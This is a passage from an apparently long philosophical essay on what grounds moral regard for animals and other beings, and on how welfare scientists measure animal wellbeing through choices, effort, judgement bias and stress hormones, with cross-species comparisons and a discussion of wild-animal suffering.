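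In 1980, the philosopher J. Baird Callicott argued from Leopold's view that if the good of the community comes first, hunters may be obliged to shoot deer that are destroying a forest, however much the deer want to live. Tom Regan, who defended the rights of individual animals, called such views "environmental fascism" because they would seem to permit killing people for the same reason. Callicott's later reply does more to protect people than to protect deer. He argued that people belong to several communities at once, and that duties to the land add to their duties to family and fellow humans without cancelling them.

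It can also be hard to tell what would be good for an ecosystem. A pond that nobody dredges may slowly fill with silt and become woodland. An ecologist can predict this in detail without knowing whether to call it the death of one community or its development into another.

### Aims without pleasure or pain

Chalmers separates aims from feelings by imagining conscious beings who can see, think and act but never feel pleasure, pain, happiness or sorrow. He calls them Vulcans, after the species in *Star Trek*, though the Vulcans on television have emotions that they have learned to control. Chalmers's Vulcans may still want to advance science or help their families because they judge these things to be important.

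As far as he knows, no human is like this. The closest cases have only part of the condition. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who is insensitive to pain, also feels little or no fear, anxiety or sadness, but she has plenty of good feelings.

Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan, a being without feelings, to save an hour's drive, and that a Vulcan's life matters about as much as a human's. He supports this with an argument about people whose feelings vary only slightly. If they matter as much as everyone else, it would be odd if losing the last trace of feeling made them matter much less. If they already matter much less, then real people with a narrow emotional range also matter less than others, which he finds obviously false.

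A defender of sentience could accept that the last trace of feeling makes a large difference. Anyone who thinks some things have moral standing and others do not may have to accept a sharp line somewhere. But the defender would still have to explain why the line should be drawn at feeling.

In *Sentience, Vulcans, and Zombies*, Shepherd describes the philosopher David DeGrazia's example of angels who are conscious but have no feelings, and who do what is right simply because it is right. DeGrazia thinks that if they don't care emotionally whether they succeed, they have nothing at stake. Shepherd finds this somewhat compelling, since such an angel might be no different morally from a computer that solves difficult problems. But Shepherd also finds the opposite judgement about Vulcans somewhat compelling.

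In reply to a similar worry, Chalmers argues that wanting something doesn't require a feeling. People do many mundane things without enjoying them, and neuroscientists distinguish the brain systems for wanting from those for liking. The philosopher Warren Quinn described a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he finds, although he doesn't enjoy it or see any point in it. Stopping him doesn't seem to matter much. A Vulcan scientist is different because she thinks her work is worth doing and can say why.

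This reply makes the Vulcan's judgements important, which makes it harder to say why she must also be conscious. Birch has suggested that what matters is that she registers her successes and failures in experience. Shepherd points out that a zombie, which has no experiences, could register them too, and that it isn't clear what registering them consciously adds if the experience feels neither good nor bad. Someone who gives Vulcans moral standing therefore has some reason to give it to zombies.

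Chalmers is unsure whether zombies matter morally. He would save one conscious human over five zombies, but he would save a whole planet of zombies over one conscious chicken, partly because he might be wrong that zombies don't matter. He is also unsure about a creature on the ocean floor that has occasional experiences of brightness and nothing else. If that creature has little or no standing, then consciousness alone can't explain why killing a Vulcan would be so bad, and her thoughts and projects must be a large part of the reason.

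A Vulcan would have no good or bad feelings for a protector to model. The protector would have to find out what the Vulcan was trying to do and whether anything was preventing it.

### Respect without welfare

In *Once More, Without Feeling*, Mogensen (2025) reaches a similar conclusion while accepting much of premise 2. He imagines Artemis, who might be an alien or a robot. She reflects on her reasons, makes mostly accurate judgements about what is worth doing, and acts on them. Nobody has manipulated her into having her values. But she never feels anything good or bad.

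Mogensen argues that nothing can be good or bad for Artemis, because what is good for someone has to resonate with her, and nothing resonates with Artemis. But he thinks that people could still wrong her, because not all duties to others are about making their lives go better. For example, it is wrong to slip meat into a vegan housemate's stew, even if the meat would improve her health, and it is just as wrong if she avoids meat for moral reasons unrelated to her own good. If the duty to let people run their own lives doesn't depend on benefiting them, it could also apply to someone whom nobody can benefit.

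Mogensen makes a similar argument about killing. It is seriously wrong to kill someone painlessly against her wishes, even if the rest of her life would contain little good for her. Except perhaps in extreme cases, it also seems about as wrong to kill an old person as a young one, although the young one usually has more to lose. He concludes that killing people is wrong mainly because they have the authority to direct their own lives, and Artemis has that authority too.

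However, all the people in these examples have feelings. Perhaps a housemate's decisions deserve respect only because things can matter to her, even when a particular decision isn't about her own good. Mogensen can reply that it still seems wrong to kill any number of Vulcans to give a hamster a huckleberry. That intuition won't persuade DeGrazia, but anyone who shares it needs to explain it, and respect for autonomy is a plausible explanation.

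If he is right, the information argument fails for Artemis at premise 1, which says that a protector has to be able to tell what is good and bad for the being. Nothing is good or bad for Artemis, so her protector has to learn what she has decided instead, and avoid obstructing it. The protector may not owe her much help. In Mogensen's example, someone who needs money for food has a claim on others that someone who wants money for her church lacks, even if she cares more about the church than about eating.

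Few beings meet the conditions that Artemis meets, and there is little reason to think octopuses do. Delon argues in *Agential value* that a less demanding condition, agency, is enough for moral standing. He holds that it is good for an agent, other things being equal, when its aims succeed, and that planning, exploring and playing can also be good for it. If he is right, Premise 2 is false even for beings that feel nothing, and an animal's protector could make progress without first settling whether the animal is sentient.

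In *Defending Sentientism*, Veit and Browning (2023) respond to similar arguments by objecting that it is a misuse of words to say that a being without experiences avoids pain or pursues pleasure. Delon could avoid those words, since a plan can fail without causing pain. A more serious difficulty is what counts as an aim. A chess program tries to win in some sense, but hardly anyone thinks that winning is good for it. Delon says that computers lack moral standing, so he needs an account of agency that excludes the program and includes simple animals. Taylor's distinction between an organism's own goals and goals given by a designer might help, but it would also exclude Artemis if someone had built her.

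### Does experience matter at all?

In *Ethics without sentience*, Kammerer gives two arguments that experience probably has no special moral importance. He assumes that minds are entirely physical and that people are mistaken about their own experiences when they look inward, because those experiences seem to be more than physical processes.

One argument against basing moral standing on consciousness concerns unclear cases. Suppose consciousness in humans turns out to be a process in which the brain broadcasts information to many of its parts at once. A rabbit's brain presumably does something similar but not identical. Kammerer thinks there will often be no fact about whether such a process is similar enough to count as conscious, so even someone who knew everything about the brains involved couldn't settle the question. People would have to decide how to use the word "conscious", and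 an animal's moral standing shouldn't depend on that decision.

The other argument is about how people know that pain is bad. Most people are certain of it because it seems obvious whenever they attend to their own pain. But if attending to pain misleads them about what pain is, they have less reason to rely on it to judge whether pain is bad.

Kammerer suggests that pain is bad because the animal wants it to stop. He thinks we can define a desire by what it does, so there can be a fact about whether an animal has one, and scientists can study it from outside. This account would suit a protector who can predict an animal's behavior well but does not know what its experience is like.

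Dung, in *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience*, replies to both arguments. He thinks unclear cases of consciousness exist but are probably rare. People's idea of consciousness includes beliefs about behaviour and brains, and these could pick out a particular process, much as the description of a clear liquid that freezes at 0°C picks out H₂O. He adds that if minds are physical, every plausible ground of moral standing, including desires and rationality, has borderline cases.

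On the second argument, Dung points out that introspection may mislead people about whether pain is physical but is reliable about whether they are in pain. When someone's foot hurts, she judges, roughly, that *this*, whatever it is, is bad. That judgement doesn't depend on the pain being non-physical.

Kammerer (2024), in *Sentientism still under threat*, replies that Dung has defended only the claim that experience sometimes matters. Kammerer had denied the stronger claim that conscious states matter in a way that very similar unconscious states do not. He also still expects many unclear cases, because the word "conscious" could equally well refer to what a brain process does or to the kind of tissue that does it.

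Dung's reply is a good defence of the belief that pain is bad. It doesn't show what makes pain bad, because "this, whatever it is" might refer to the feeling, the wish for it to stop, or both. Which of these it refers to may make little practical difference for an octopus with an injured arm, since an animal that feels pain will normally want it to stop.

A being's desires are a less useful guide to how we should treat it when it wants something that harms it. A dog may want chocolate, which is poisonous to dogs, more than any other food. An owner who knew only what the dog wanted would give it the chocolate. To do better, she would have to know something about its health or what it will want once it is ill.

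### The demand that comes before understanding

All of these views require a protector to learn something about a being before deciding what she owes it. The French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas thought this was the wrong order. In *Totality and Infinity* (1961), he argued that meeting another person puts someone under an obligation before she understands anything about him. Her most basic obligation is not to kill him. Levinas called what she encounters the other's "face", meaning his vulnerability and his appeal to her more than his features.

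Levinas also thought that comprehending something could be a way of taking possession of it. To comprehend something, in his sense, is to fit it into categories one already has, which makes it easier to control. A forester comprehends a tree in this way when he sees it as three cubic metres of timber. A social worker does something similar if she decides after two minutes that she knows a client's type and stops listening to him.

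If Levinas is right, a protector's inability to comprehend another being doesn't weaken her obligation to it. Admitting that inability may even protect it from some mistakes. The keeper who bought a companion for a solitary octopus went wrong because she assumed it was like her. But she also needed to know more about octopuses, so refusing to learn wouldn't have helped. Levinas himself wrote about giving bread to the hungry, which helps only because people can eat bread.

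Levinas was unsure whether his account of ethics applied to animals. When interviewers asked him in 1986 whether animals had faces, he said he didn't know whether a snake had one. Yet he had written affectionately about Bobby, a stray dog that greeted him and other Jewish prisoners of war in Germany when the people around them treated them as less than human. His hesitation is awkward for his view, because if the ethical demand comes before any question about what kind of being the other is, it is hard to see why the other's species should matter.

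In *Eating Meat and Eating People* (1978), Cora Diamond criticises philosophers who derive duties to animals from their interests or capacities. People don't eat their dead, even when someone has died in an accident and the meat would be good, and this can't be because a corpse has interests. Diamond thinks that not being food is part of what people understand a human being to be, and that they learn this from funerals, names and shared meals. They can also come to see an animal as a *fellow creature*, a mortal being that shares life on earth with them and might be company. Someone who sees a bird this way can pity it without a theory about what it feels.

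Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel extended Levinas's approach in *Facing Animals* (2014). They argue that asking which properties give a being moral standing makes humans the judges of who counts. They would rather ask how people come to relate to some animals as others and to some as things. Naming an animal encourages people to relate to it as an other, while keeping it out of sight on an industrial farm encourages them to relate to it as a thing. Both philosophers have made similar arguments about robots, holding that how people and machines live together matters more than whether a machine has a mind.

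These views are poor guides to who deserves moral consideration. If moral standing depended on people's actual relations with others, an animal would lose its standing if people despised it, and a manufacturer could create standing by giving a machine large eyes. Diamond's view has a similar problem, since people who see some animals as fellow creatures see other animals as vermin.

Coeckelbergh and Gunkel could reply that criticism begins with actual relations. Someone who has lived with a pig may come to think that the barn, by hiding the other pigs, has kept her from noticing something. That is a good point about how people change their minds. But if she has noticed something, there must have been a fact about the pigs to notice, such as that they can suffer, which the relation helped her discover but didn't create.

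These views also give little practical guidance, which is partly true of every ground of regard. *Theories of Moral Considerability* (1000-Word Philosophy, 2022) explains that knowing animals deserve moral consideration isn't enough to tell whether it is wrong to eat them. One also has to know whether they have rights, or how to weigh their interests against other interests. But someone who thinks suffering matters at least knows that she should look for ways to reduce it. Someone moved by the face of an octopus knows that she mustn't treat it as a thing, but not how warm to keep its water.

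Otherness and relation seem more useful for explaining regard than for justifying it. They describe how a protector can come to care about a being before she understands it and without feeling what it feels. This is further evidence against premise A of the motive argument. Once she cares, she needs one of the other grounds to know what to look for.

The table lists what she would have to know to apply each ground, and includes sentience for comparison. Several grounds require knowing that a being has experiences, but none requires knowing what those experiences are like.

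| Ground of regard | What a protector must know to apply it | A case that remains hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentience | That the being can feel good or bad, and what makes it do so | An animal that nobody has studied |
| A good of its own | What keeps an organism of that kind healthy | A sick dog and the bacteria infecting it |
| The good of a sentient animal | That the animal is sentient, and how animals of its kind live | A caged bird that a drug keeps content |
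| The health of an ecosystem | How its species, soil and water affect each other | A pond that is turning into a wood |
| Conscious aims | That the being is conscious, and what it is trying to do | A zombie with the same aims |
| Autonomy | That the being acts on its own judgement of reasons, and what it has decided | A being that cannot tell anyone its decisions |
| Agency or desire | What the being seeks and avoids | A dog that wants chocolate |
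| The demand of the other | That there is another being there | A snake, or a robot |
| Fellowship or relation | How people and the being live together, or could | Farmed fish that nobody ever meets |

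## Judging welfare from the outside

To apply most of these grounds, a protector has to find out how a being that can't talk is doing. Animal-welfare scientists use *welfare indicators*, outward measures they treat as evidence of how well an animal's life is going. The main ones are what an animal chooses, how hard it will work for something, how it responds to an ambiguous signal, and what happens in its body. If these measures are good enough, premise 3 of the information argument is false, because a protector could tell whether an animal is doing better or worse without modelling what it feels.

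### Choices

In the simplest test, researchers offer an animal two options and record which one it takes. The Oxford biologist Marian Stamp Dawkins has argued for decades that people should consult animals this way. *Animal welfare with and without consciousness* (Dawkins, 2017) mentions tests of whether cows prefer to feed in a shed or at pasture, and whether zoo animals prefer to be visible to visitors or hidden.

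Researchers can also test whether an animal avoids a place where it has been treated in a certain way. Farmers sometimes used an electric current to keep sheep still during shearing. In a 1986 experiment by Rushen, which Dawkins describes, sheep learned to avoid the place where this had happened much more than a place where people had sheared them without the current. Someone watching the shearing could easily have concluded that the current made it less unpleasant, since a sheep that can't struggle looks calmer.

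A choice only ranks the options on offer, so the sheep may have disliked both kinds of shearing. It also reflects what the animal wants at that moment. A cow that walks into the shed may only want the feed there. Animals can also be wary of anything new, so a hen that has always lived in a cage might at first choose a cage over a field.

### What an animal will pay

Because a choice alone doesn't show how much an animal wants something, researchers measure this by making the animal work for it and then increasing the work required.

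Farmed mink live in wire cages about 90 centimetres long, while wild mink patrol territories of one to four kilometres and dive for prey. Defenders of fur farming argue that farmed mink have adapted, because they are healthy and breed well. Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001), in *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink*, tested this by measuring how hard mink would work to reach things that farm cages lack.

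The authors' draft of the paper, *The welfare of fur-farmed mink*, describes the procedure. Eight males and eight females each had a normal farm cage with doors to seven compartments. One contained a pool of water, and others contained a raised platform, a nest of hay, a plastic tunnel, toys such as tennis balls, or unfamiliar objects such as traffic cones. The last was empty, to check whether the mink simply wanted more space. The researchers weighted the doors with loads of up to 1.25 kilograms, keeping each load in place for a week, and counted the visits. They then calculated four measures, most of them borrowed from economics:

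- *Price elasticity* is how steeply visits fall as the door gets heavier. It is the slope of a line plotting the logarithm of visits against the logarithm of price. A slope near zero means that the animal keeps coming whatever the price.
- *Reservation price* is the heaviest door an animal will push to get in.
- *Total expenditure* is the total effort it spends on a compartment over the six weeks.
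- *Consumer surplus* is the area under a graph of price against visits. It estimates how much an animal gains from a compartment beyond what it has to pay.

The pool ranked first on all four measures, although these mink had grown up on farms and came from stock bred in captivity for more than seventy generations.

How hard an animal works for something depends on its strength as well as on how much it wants it, and the measurement also depends on what researchers count. If they count visits, a mink that swims once for an hour scores lower than one that takes several short swims. The experiment also shows only what mink want once they know about a pool, not whether a mink that has never swum misses it. And an animal may work hard for something that doesn't benefit it, as rats do for cocaine.

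### Ambiguous signals

Anxious and depressed people tend to expect the worst when a situation is unclear. If animals do the same, their guesses about an unclear signal might reveal their mood even after they have left the place that caused it. Gazzano, Ciurli and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing affective states in domestic dogs through judgment bias tasks*, credit Harding, Paul and Mendl with the first animal version of this test, a 2004 experiment on rats.

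The rats learned to press a lever when they heard one tone, which earned them food, and to leave it alone when they heard another, which spared them thirty seconds of loud noise. Some of them then moved into unpredictable housing, where they might find their cage tilted, their bedding damp or a strange rat inside. After nine days, the researchers played tones between the two the rats had learned. Rats from the unpredictable housing were slower to press the lever for the food tone and the tones close to it. They also tended to press less often, but that difference could have been due to chance. They ate as eagerly as the other rats and were just as active, so they probably weren't just less hungry or more sluggish. The published statistics imply only nine rats in total.

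*Optimism, pessimism and judgement bias in animals* (Lagisz, Zidar and colleagues, 2020) combined 459 judgement bias results from 71 studies of 22 species, from bees to monkeys. Animals in better conditions responded more optimistically, by an average of 0.20 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.37). The average rose to about 0.6 when the researchers kept only the largest effect in the expected direction from each comparison, but that selection biases the average upward. Results varied widely between studies, and only about a quarter came from experiments that reported keeping testers unaware of each animal's treatment.

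Lagisz and colleagues conclude that the test is valid, and the average effect supports them. But an effect this small is not much help in judging a particular animal. If a keeper tested one animal from good conditions and one from bad, the first would be more optimistic only about 56% of the time. Reliably detecting the difference would take around 400 animals in each group.

Individual results can also be misleading because the test requires learning. In most versions for dogs, a bowl in one corner always contains food and a bowl in another never does, and researchers time how quickly the dog approaches a bowl placed between the two bowls. Gazzano and colleagues describe a study of 16 laboratory Labradors in which spatial-learning ability accounted for about 56% of the variation in approach times. A dog that hesitates may therefore be gloomy or have a poor memory for where things are. Across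 32 studies of dogs, Gazzano and colleagues found that repeated tests of the same dog often gave different results and that the results only partly matched other signs of welfare.

### Stress hormones

Physiological measures seem more objective because an animal can't easily fake them. Researchers commonly measure cortisol, a hormone the body releases under stress, in blood, saliva, urine or droppings.

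Mason and colleagues used cortisol to check their results on how hard mink would work for each resource. They shut seven male and seven female mink out of one compartment at a time for 24 hours and collected their urine. Cortisol rose by 34% when the mink couldn't reach the pool and by 50% when they couldn't reach their food. It didn't rise when they lost the hay nest or the empty compartment. The draft reports no significant difference between the effects of losing the pool and losing food, but its test statistic (t = 2.47, with fourteen animals) would normally count as significant. One or the other is probably a mistake, though this doesn't affect the contrast between the pool and the nest.

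Cortisol is ambiguous too. Dawkins points out that it rises both when an animal meets a predator and when it expects food or sex. *Judgment Bias Responses in Domestic Dog Puppies at 60 Days of Age* (2026) makes the same point about most spontaneous reactions, which mainly reflect how aroused an animal is rather than whether it feels good or bad. Hormones also respond to exercise, and the mink whose cortisol rose most after losing the pool had also become more active.

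Cortisol can rise with either frustration or pleasant excitement, so Dawkins proposes interpreting it together with the animal's choices. Mink had pushed heavy doors to reach the pool, so when their cortisol rose after the door closed, frustration was the better explanation.

### Health and having what it wants

All four indicators are supposed to measure welfare, but scientists disagree about what welfare is. *Animal welfare definitions, frameworks, and assessment tools*, a 2025 review, reports that nearly sixty years of research haven't produced a commonly accepted definition.

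Dawkins once thought that welfare was a matter of what animals feel, but she now considers that a mistake. She proposes that an animal has good welfare if it is healthy and has what it wants, both of which scientists can measure without settling whether the animal is conscious. She doesn't deny that animals have feelings. In *Who is Conscious?*, Dawkins (2026) explains that she wrote her latest book because she was annoyed by how certain people had become about animal minds on weak evidence, and that questioning the evidence is different from rejecting the conclusion.

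Good health isn't enough for good welfare because animals evolved wants that make them act before they are harmed. They get hungry long before they starve, and they flee before a predator touches them. Those wants persist in captivity even when the danger is gone. A caged migratory bird may be well fed and safe from hawks, yet it will spend hours fluttering against the bars in migration season. On Dawkins's definition, its welfare is poor, whether or not anyone can show that it feels distressed.

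We can also use her definition to test well-meant improvements. If a zoo gives an animal a toy that it ignores and that does nothing for its health, it is hard to argue that the toy has made the animal better off. The keeper who bought a companion for a solitary octopus could have applied the same test first.

Animals can want things that harm them, as when a dog wants chocolate. Dawkins includes health in her definition of welfare for this reason, but that helps less when health and wants conflict for an animal's whole life. Breeders have selected meat chickens to grow so fast that the parent birds become obese and die early if they eat as much as they like. Farmers therefore restrict their food, and the birds are hungry much of the time. Dawkins's definition correctly implies that something is wrong with both ways of feeding them. We can't use it to tell which is worse, but it does give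 us a reason to look for a third option, such as a bulky feed with fewer calories, and then check whether the birds still search for more food.

Birch makes a more fundamental objection in *Should animal welfare be defined in terms of consciousness?*, using the example of the paramecium, a single-celled organism that backs away from acid. A paramecium can be healthy or unhealthy, and it has states that drive it towards some things and away from others. But someone who ignores those states does nothing wrong, or at least nothing nearly as bad as ignoring a conscious animal's. Birch concludes that Dawkins has made welfare easier to measure by leaving out most of what makes it important.

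Someone who thinks that aims matter without feelings, as Delon does, will be less troubled by this. Dawkins says that her definition is meant to supplement ethical concern for conscious animals, not replace it. In practice the two definitions often lead to the same care. Under either one, an octopus keeper should give her animal clean water and a den it will use. The difference matters when a government has to decide which species to protect, since Dawkins's definition would apply even to animals that feel nothing. *Near and Dear?* (2024) discusses Dawkins's definition as an option for species very distant from humans, which an account of welfare based on feelings may not fit.

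### Checking a measure against a feeling

Scientists can't check an indicator of an animal's fear against the fear itself, the way a technician can check a breathalyser against the alcohol in a blood sample. The philosophers Heather Browning and Walter Veit discuss this difficulty in *The Measurement Problem of Consciousness* (2020). Scientists develop indicators of feelings by studying humans, who can say what they experienced, and then apply them to animals that can't. The link between an indicator and a feeling might not hold in the new species, and scientists can't observe the feeling directly to find out.

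For example, to find out whether a test using ambiguous signals detects a bad mood, researchers need animals that they know to be in one. Lagisz and colleagues had to infer the animals' mood from what each study's researchers expected the treatment to do, or from whether the animals would work to get or avoid it. If rats in a cage with tunnels and toys turn out to be no more optimistic than rats in a bare one, the test may have missed an improvement in their mood, or the tunnels and toys may not have made them any happier.

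Researchers can partly check the judgement bias test by giving animals drugs whose effects on mood people have reported. Neville, Nakagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Pharmacological manipulations of judgement bias*, reviewed twenty such studies and found that mood-altering drugs affected animals' judgements. Drugs that cause anxiety or depression had larger effects than drugs that relieve them. But antidepressants that act on the adrenaline system made animals more pessimistic. The test may be flawed, these drugs may have different effects in animals, or they may have made the animals feel worse, and the results don't show which. The evidence from humans is better, because their scores on a version of the test correlate with the anxiety and mood they report.

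Even a perfect match with a drug would not rule out the possibility that worries Dawkins most, that an animal might have a negative state without feeling it. People break into a sweat when an angry face appears too briefly for them to notice it. Some people with damage to the visual part of the brain can guess whether a face is happy or angry while insisting that they see nothing. If human bodies can react to a threat without conscious fear, animals' bodies might do the same.

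Birch thinks this is Dawkins's strongest argument, but he considers the evidence suggestive at best. The people in these experiments didn't consciously see the face, but it may still have produced a feeling that made them sweat. Some patients with this kind of blindness have been able to report whether an unseen face gave them a good or bad feeling. In a study that seemed to show the opposite, the researchers told 19 people to use their feelings as a guide, and only four of them tried.

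Browning recommends looking for agreement between indicators that work in different ways. Each can mislead, but for different reasons. For example, weak muscles might keep a mink from pushing a heavy door, but they wouldn't raise its cortisol when the door closed. If several measures change together when a farmer alters one thing, they most likely share a cause, such as a change in the animal's welfare.

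This only works if the measures are independent. The four measures of effort in the mink experiment all came from the same visits through the same doors, so their agreement adds little. The agreement between effort and cortisol is stronger evidence. But indicators can also disagree. Gazzano and colleagues found that optimism in dogs only partly matched other signs, and in such cases a keeper has to decide which indicator to believe.

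Agreement among indicators also doesn't prove that their shared cause is a feeling. An unconscious state that made an animal avoid danger, expect the worst and release cortisol would change every indicator in the same way as conscious fear would. Adding more indicators wouldn't help if the same state controlled them all.

As with the stressed crayfish, the indicators can still give a protector good evidence that if mink feel anything about losing the pool, it is something bad. Once she has decided to give mink the benefit of the doubt, she can measure their cortisol without settling each time whether they feel anything.

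### Patients who cannot respond

Most of these methods depend on the animal's behavior. But some people with severe brain injuries are aware of their surroundings and do nothing that anyone can interpret.

In *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (2024), Bodien and colleagues studied 241 patients who gave no visible response to commands. The researchers repeatedly asked them to imagine an action, such as opening and closing a hand, and then to stop. Meanwhile, they recorded each patient's brain activity with a scanner, scalp electrodes, or both. Sixty patients, or 25%, showed activity that followed the instructions.

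The true proportion could be higher. The same researchers tested 112 patients who *could* visibly follow commands, and only 43 (38%) passed, so a patient who fails may still be aware. In 2025, researchers at Columbia University linked this hidden awareness to spindles, brief bursts of brain activity during sleep. Doctors might be able to use spindles to decide whom to test more thoroughly.

Following an instruction shows that a patient is aware, but not how she feels. Researchers can sometimes find out by asking. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Birch describes how patients in a scanner answered yes-or-no questions by imagining one activity for yes and another, such as finding their way around their house, for no. In 2012 the neuroscientist Adrian Owen's team used this method to ask Scott Routley, a Canadian whom doctors had considered vegetative for more than a decade, whether he was in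 pain. His brain activity indicated that he was not.

Nobody can do this with an octopus, because the method depends on a language the patients had learned before they were injured. But their cases, like Kate Bainbridge's, show that a lack of behaviour is poor evidence of a lack of awareness, even in humans, a species doctors know very well.

### Comparing one species with another

A farmer with a limited budget may have to choose between helping her pigs and helping her chickens. She can't tell from any of the indicators so far which animals are suffering more.

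Browning explains in *Welfare comparisons within and across species* (2023) why measurements alone can't show which of two animals feels worse. Suppose one animal's cortisol rises by 30% and another's by 60%. The second animal may feel worse, or it may feel the same and have a body that releases more cortisol. Within a species, researchers can usually assume that similar bodies connect feelings to hormones in similar ways. That assumption is fairly safe for two hens of the same breed, weaker for a hen and a pig, and close to useless for a hen and a bee, because bees don't produce cortisol.

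The research organisation Rethink Priorities attempted such comparisons anyway, in a project led by the philosopher Bob Fischer. It estimated each species' *welfare range*, the difference between the best and worst an individual can feel at a time, with the human range set at 1. The researchers assumed that welfare consists entirely of feelings and that the worst feelings are as bad as the best are good. They then searched the scientific literature on eleven farmed species for evidence of about ninety traits that might go with a wider range, such as anxiety-like behaviour, play and various kinds of learning. They converted the traits into estimates using several models, each based on a different view of how the traits relate to feeling, then combined the models and adjusted the results for the chance that the species isn't sentient.

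The table gives some of the estimates that Rethink Priorities published in 2023. The low and high figures mark the 5th and 95th percentiles.

| Species | Low | Median | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pigs | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 |
| Octopuses | 0.004 | 0.213 | 1.471 |
| Salmon | 0 | 0.056 | 0.513 |
| Shrimps | 0 | 0.031 | 1.149 |
| Black soldier flies | 0 | 0.013 | 0.196 |

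On the median figures, a chicken's worst possible hour is about a third as bad as a human's. To compare two animals, the farmer would also need to know how close each is to its own worst, and for how long. Welfare scientists can help with that, since it only requires comparing an animal with others of its kind.

A serious criticism is that nobody has shown that animals with more of the traits have stronger feelings. An animal that can distinguish a hundred levels of pain might be capable of much worse pain than one that can distinguish only ten, or it might just divide the same range into finer steps. The relationship could even be reversed, because an animal that can't work out why it hurts, or remember what to avoid, might need stronger pain than a clever animal does to warn it of danger. Counting traits can't show which of these possibilities is true, and running more models doesn't help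 if they all assume that more traits mean more feeling.

The width of the estimates reflects some of this uncertainty. A shrimp's welfare range could be zero or larger than a human's. As with the hens and the worms, the farmer has to make some comparison, which is a good reason to make the assumptions explicit but not to trust the median. These numbers give little support to a decision that would change if a chicken's range were 0.1 instead of 0.3.

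In *Dimensions of animal wellbeing*, Dung (2023) proposes comparing animals along several dimensions and contrasts this with Browning's approach, which relies on the tools of welfare science. One animal could then rank above another on one dimension and below it on a different one. Such a comparison is probably closer to the truth than a single number, but a farmer would still have to decide how much each dimension counts.

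### More than pain

Much of the research on whether animals are sentient concerns pain, partly because pain is easier to test for than contentment. As a result, someone protecting an animal may know how to avoid injuring it but not how to give it a good life. *A consensus on the definition of positive animal welfare* (Rault, 2025) defines positive welfare as including good experiences that come from having choices and pursuing goals, as well as health and freedom from suffering.

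In 2026, Lane and Clayton argued that the law should reflect this for invertebrates too. To establish that an animal's welfare is at stake, they would keep the eight criteria that Birch's team used for octopuses and crabs, which mostly concern responses to harm. They would use an earlier framework to find out what else the animal needs. It describes an animal's experience along five dimensions: how richly it perceives the world, how finely it evaluates things as good or bad, how unified its experience is at any moment, how far its experience connects past and future, and whether it has a sense of itself. The result would be a profile for each kind of animal, showing where captivity is likely to impoverish its life. Lane and Clayton want governments to turn these profiles into legal standards of care, with expert advice and regular reviews.

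*Animal sentience research* gives one reason the earlier criteria were narrower. They helped summarise existing evidence for lawmakers, and that evidence was largely about pain. Extending the law to the rest of an animal's life would therefore require much new research.

The profiles would help researchers choose what to test, but they couldn't replace the tests. An octopus that tastes with its suckers and sees polarised light probably has rich perceptions, so a bare tank might deprive it of a lot. That doesn't mean it would welcome any particular addition, so a keeper who puts in rocks, shells and a jar with a crab inside still has to watch whether the animal explores them or retreats to its den.

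## Protecting freedom and options instead of feelings

Premise 1 of the information argument is that reliable protection requires telling what is good and bad for the being. A protector may be able to avoid this requirement if the being looks after itself. Such a being already seeks out much of what is good for it, so perhaps the protector only has to guard the conditions in which it can do so. Someone who keeps traffic out of a meadow helps the hares there without knowing which plants they prefer. A protector could also give the being a representative with legal powers, or try to keep its options open.

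### Leaving wild animals alone

Taylor thought that one of the duties people owe wild organisms is non-interference. Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka gave this duty a political form in *Zoopolis* (2011). They think no one may harm or kill any animal for human benefit. In their view, people's other duties to an animal depend on its relation to human society, much as a state owes different things to citizens, foreign residents and people abroad. Domesticated animals should count as fellow citizens, with a claim to health care. Animals that live among people without being domesticated, such as city pigeons, should have some of the rights of residents. Wild animals should have sovereignty over the places where they live.

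Donaldson and Kymlicka (2013), in *A Defense of Animal Citizens and Sovereigns*, explain that sovereignty is a tool for protecting important interests against standard threats, such as conquest and displacement. Wild animals face these threats from people, and many of them can't live anywhere else. A swift fox adapted to the short-grass prairie of Saskatchewan needs that prairie, and a right to roam the whole earth would be worthless to it. The fox and its prey hardly form a community, but they depend on the same habitat, so Donaldson and Kymlicka would give sovereignty to the habitat's animals together. People would have to stop building roads and mines in wild territory and stop polluting it.

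A government could protect animals' freedom and options largely by mapping their territories and migration routes, which are fairly predictable and which conservation agencies already record. Officials would have to know what the animals depend on, but not how they feel.

### Suffering in nature

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng doubted that wild animals' lives go well, and in *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995) he proposed a science that would study the net happiness of living things. Horta (2013), in *Zoopolis, Intervention, and the State of Nature*, uses population biology to argue against leaving wild animals alone. A female giant Pacific octopus lays tens of thousands of eggs. If the population is stable, only about two of her young live to replace her and her mate. The rest starve, get eaten or die in some other way, mostly very early. If hatchlings can suffer, most octopus lives may contain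 little besides pain.

Animals that reproduce this way vastly outnumber those that raise a few young with care, as elephants do. Horta therefore compares wild animal communities to failed states. Few people who knew how to help would respect the sovereignty of a country where nearly every child died in its first week.

How bad life is in nature depends on when young animals begin to feel anything, and how strongly. Ng's paper used an evolutionary model to argue that suffering probably exceeds enjoyment in nature. Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, found an error in that argument. The model assumes that feelings use up an animal's resources, which limits how strong they can be. Within that limit, natural selection favours the largest possible difference between how good it feels to succeed in reproducing and how bad it feels to fail. When failure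 is common, creating that difference through intense suffering uses more resources than creating it through intense enjoyment, so although more animals suffer, selection favours milder suffering for each and stronger enjoyment for those that succeed.

The corrected model doesn't settle whether enjoyment outweighs suffering. If ten animals fail for every one that succeeds, enjoyment outweighs suffering in the version that Groff and Ng work out when the available resources support only weak feelings, and the reverse is true when they support strong ones. The model contains no measurements of actual animals, so it gives neither side much support.

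Donaldson and Kymlicka accept that many animals of fast-breeding species have little chance of a flourishing life, but they object mainly to what intervention would require. To stop falcons from eating songbirds, people would have to confine the two separately and feed both, and do the same for countless other species. Horta points out that domesticated animals can live well in sanctuaries while depending on people. Donaldson and Kymlicka answer that a sanctuary gives a rescued farm animal more freedom than it had before, but would give a falcon less. They also compare wild communities with human ones. Some countries have murder rates almost a hundred times higher than others, yet no one would let Japan take over Honduras to make it safer, because Hondurans have an interest in running their own lives.

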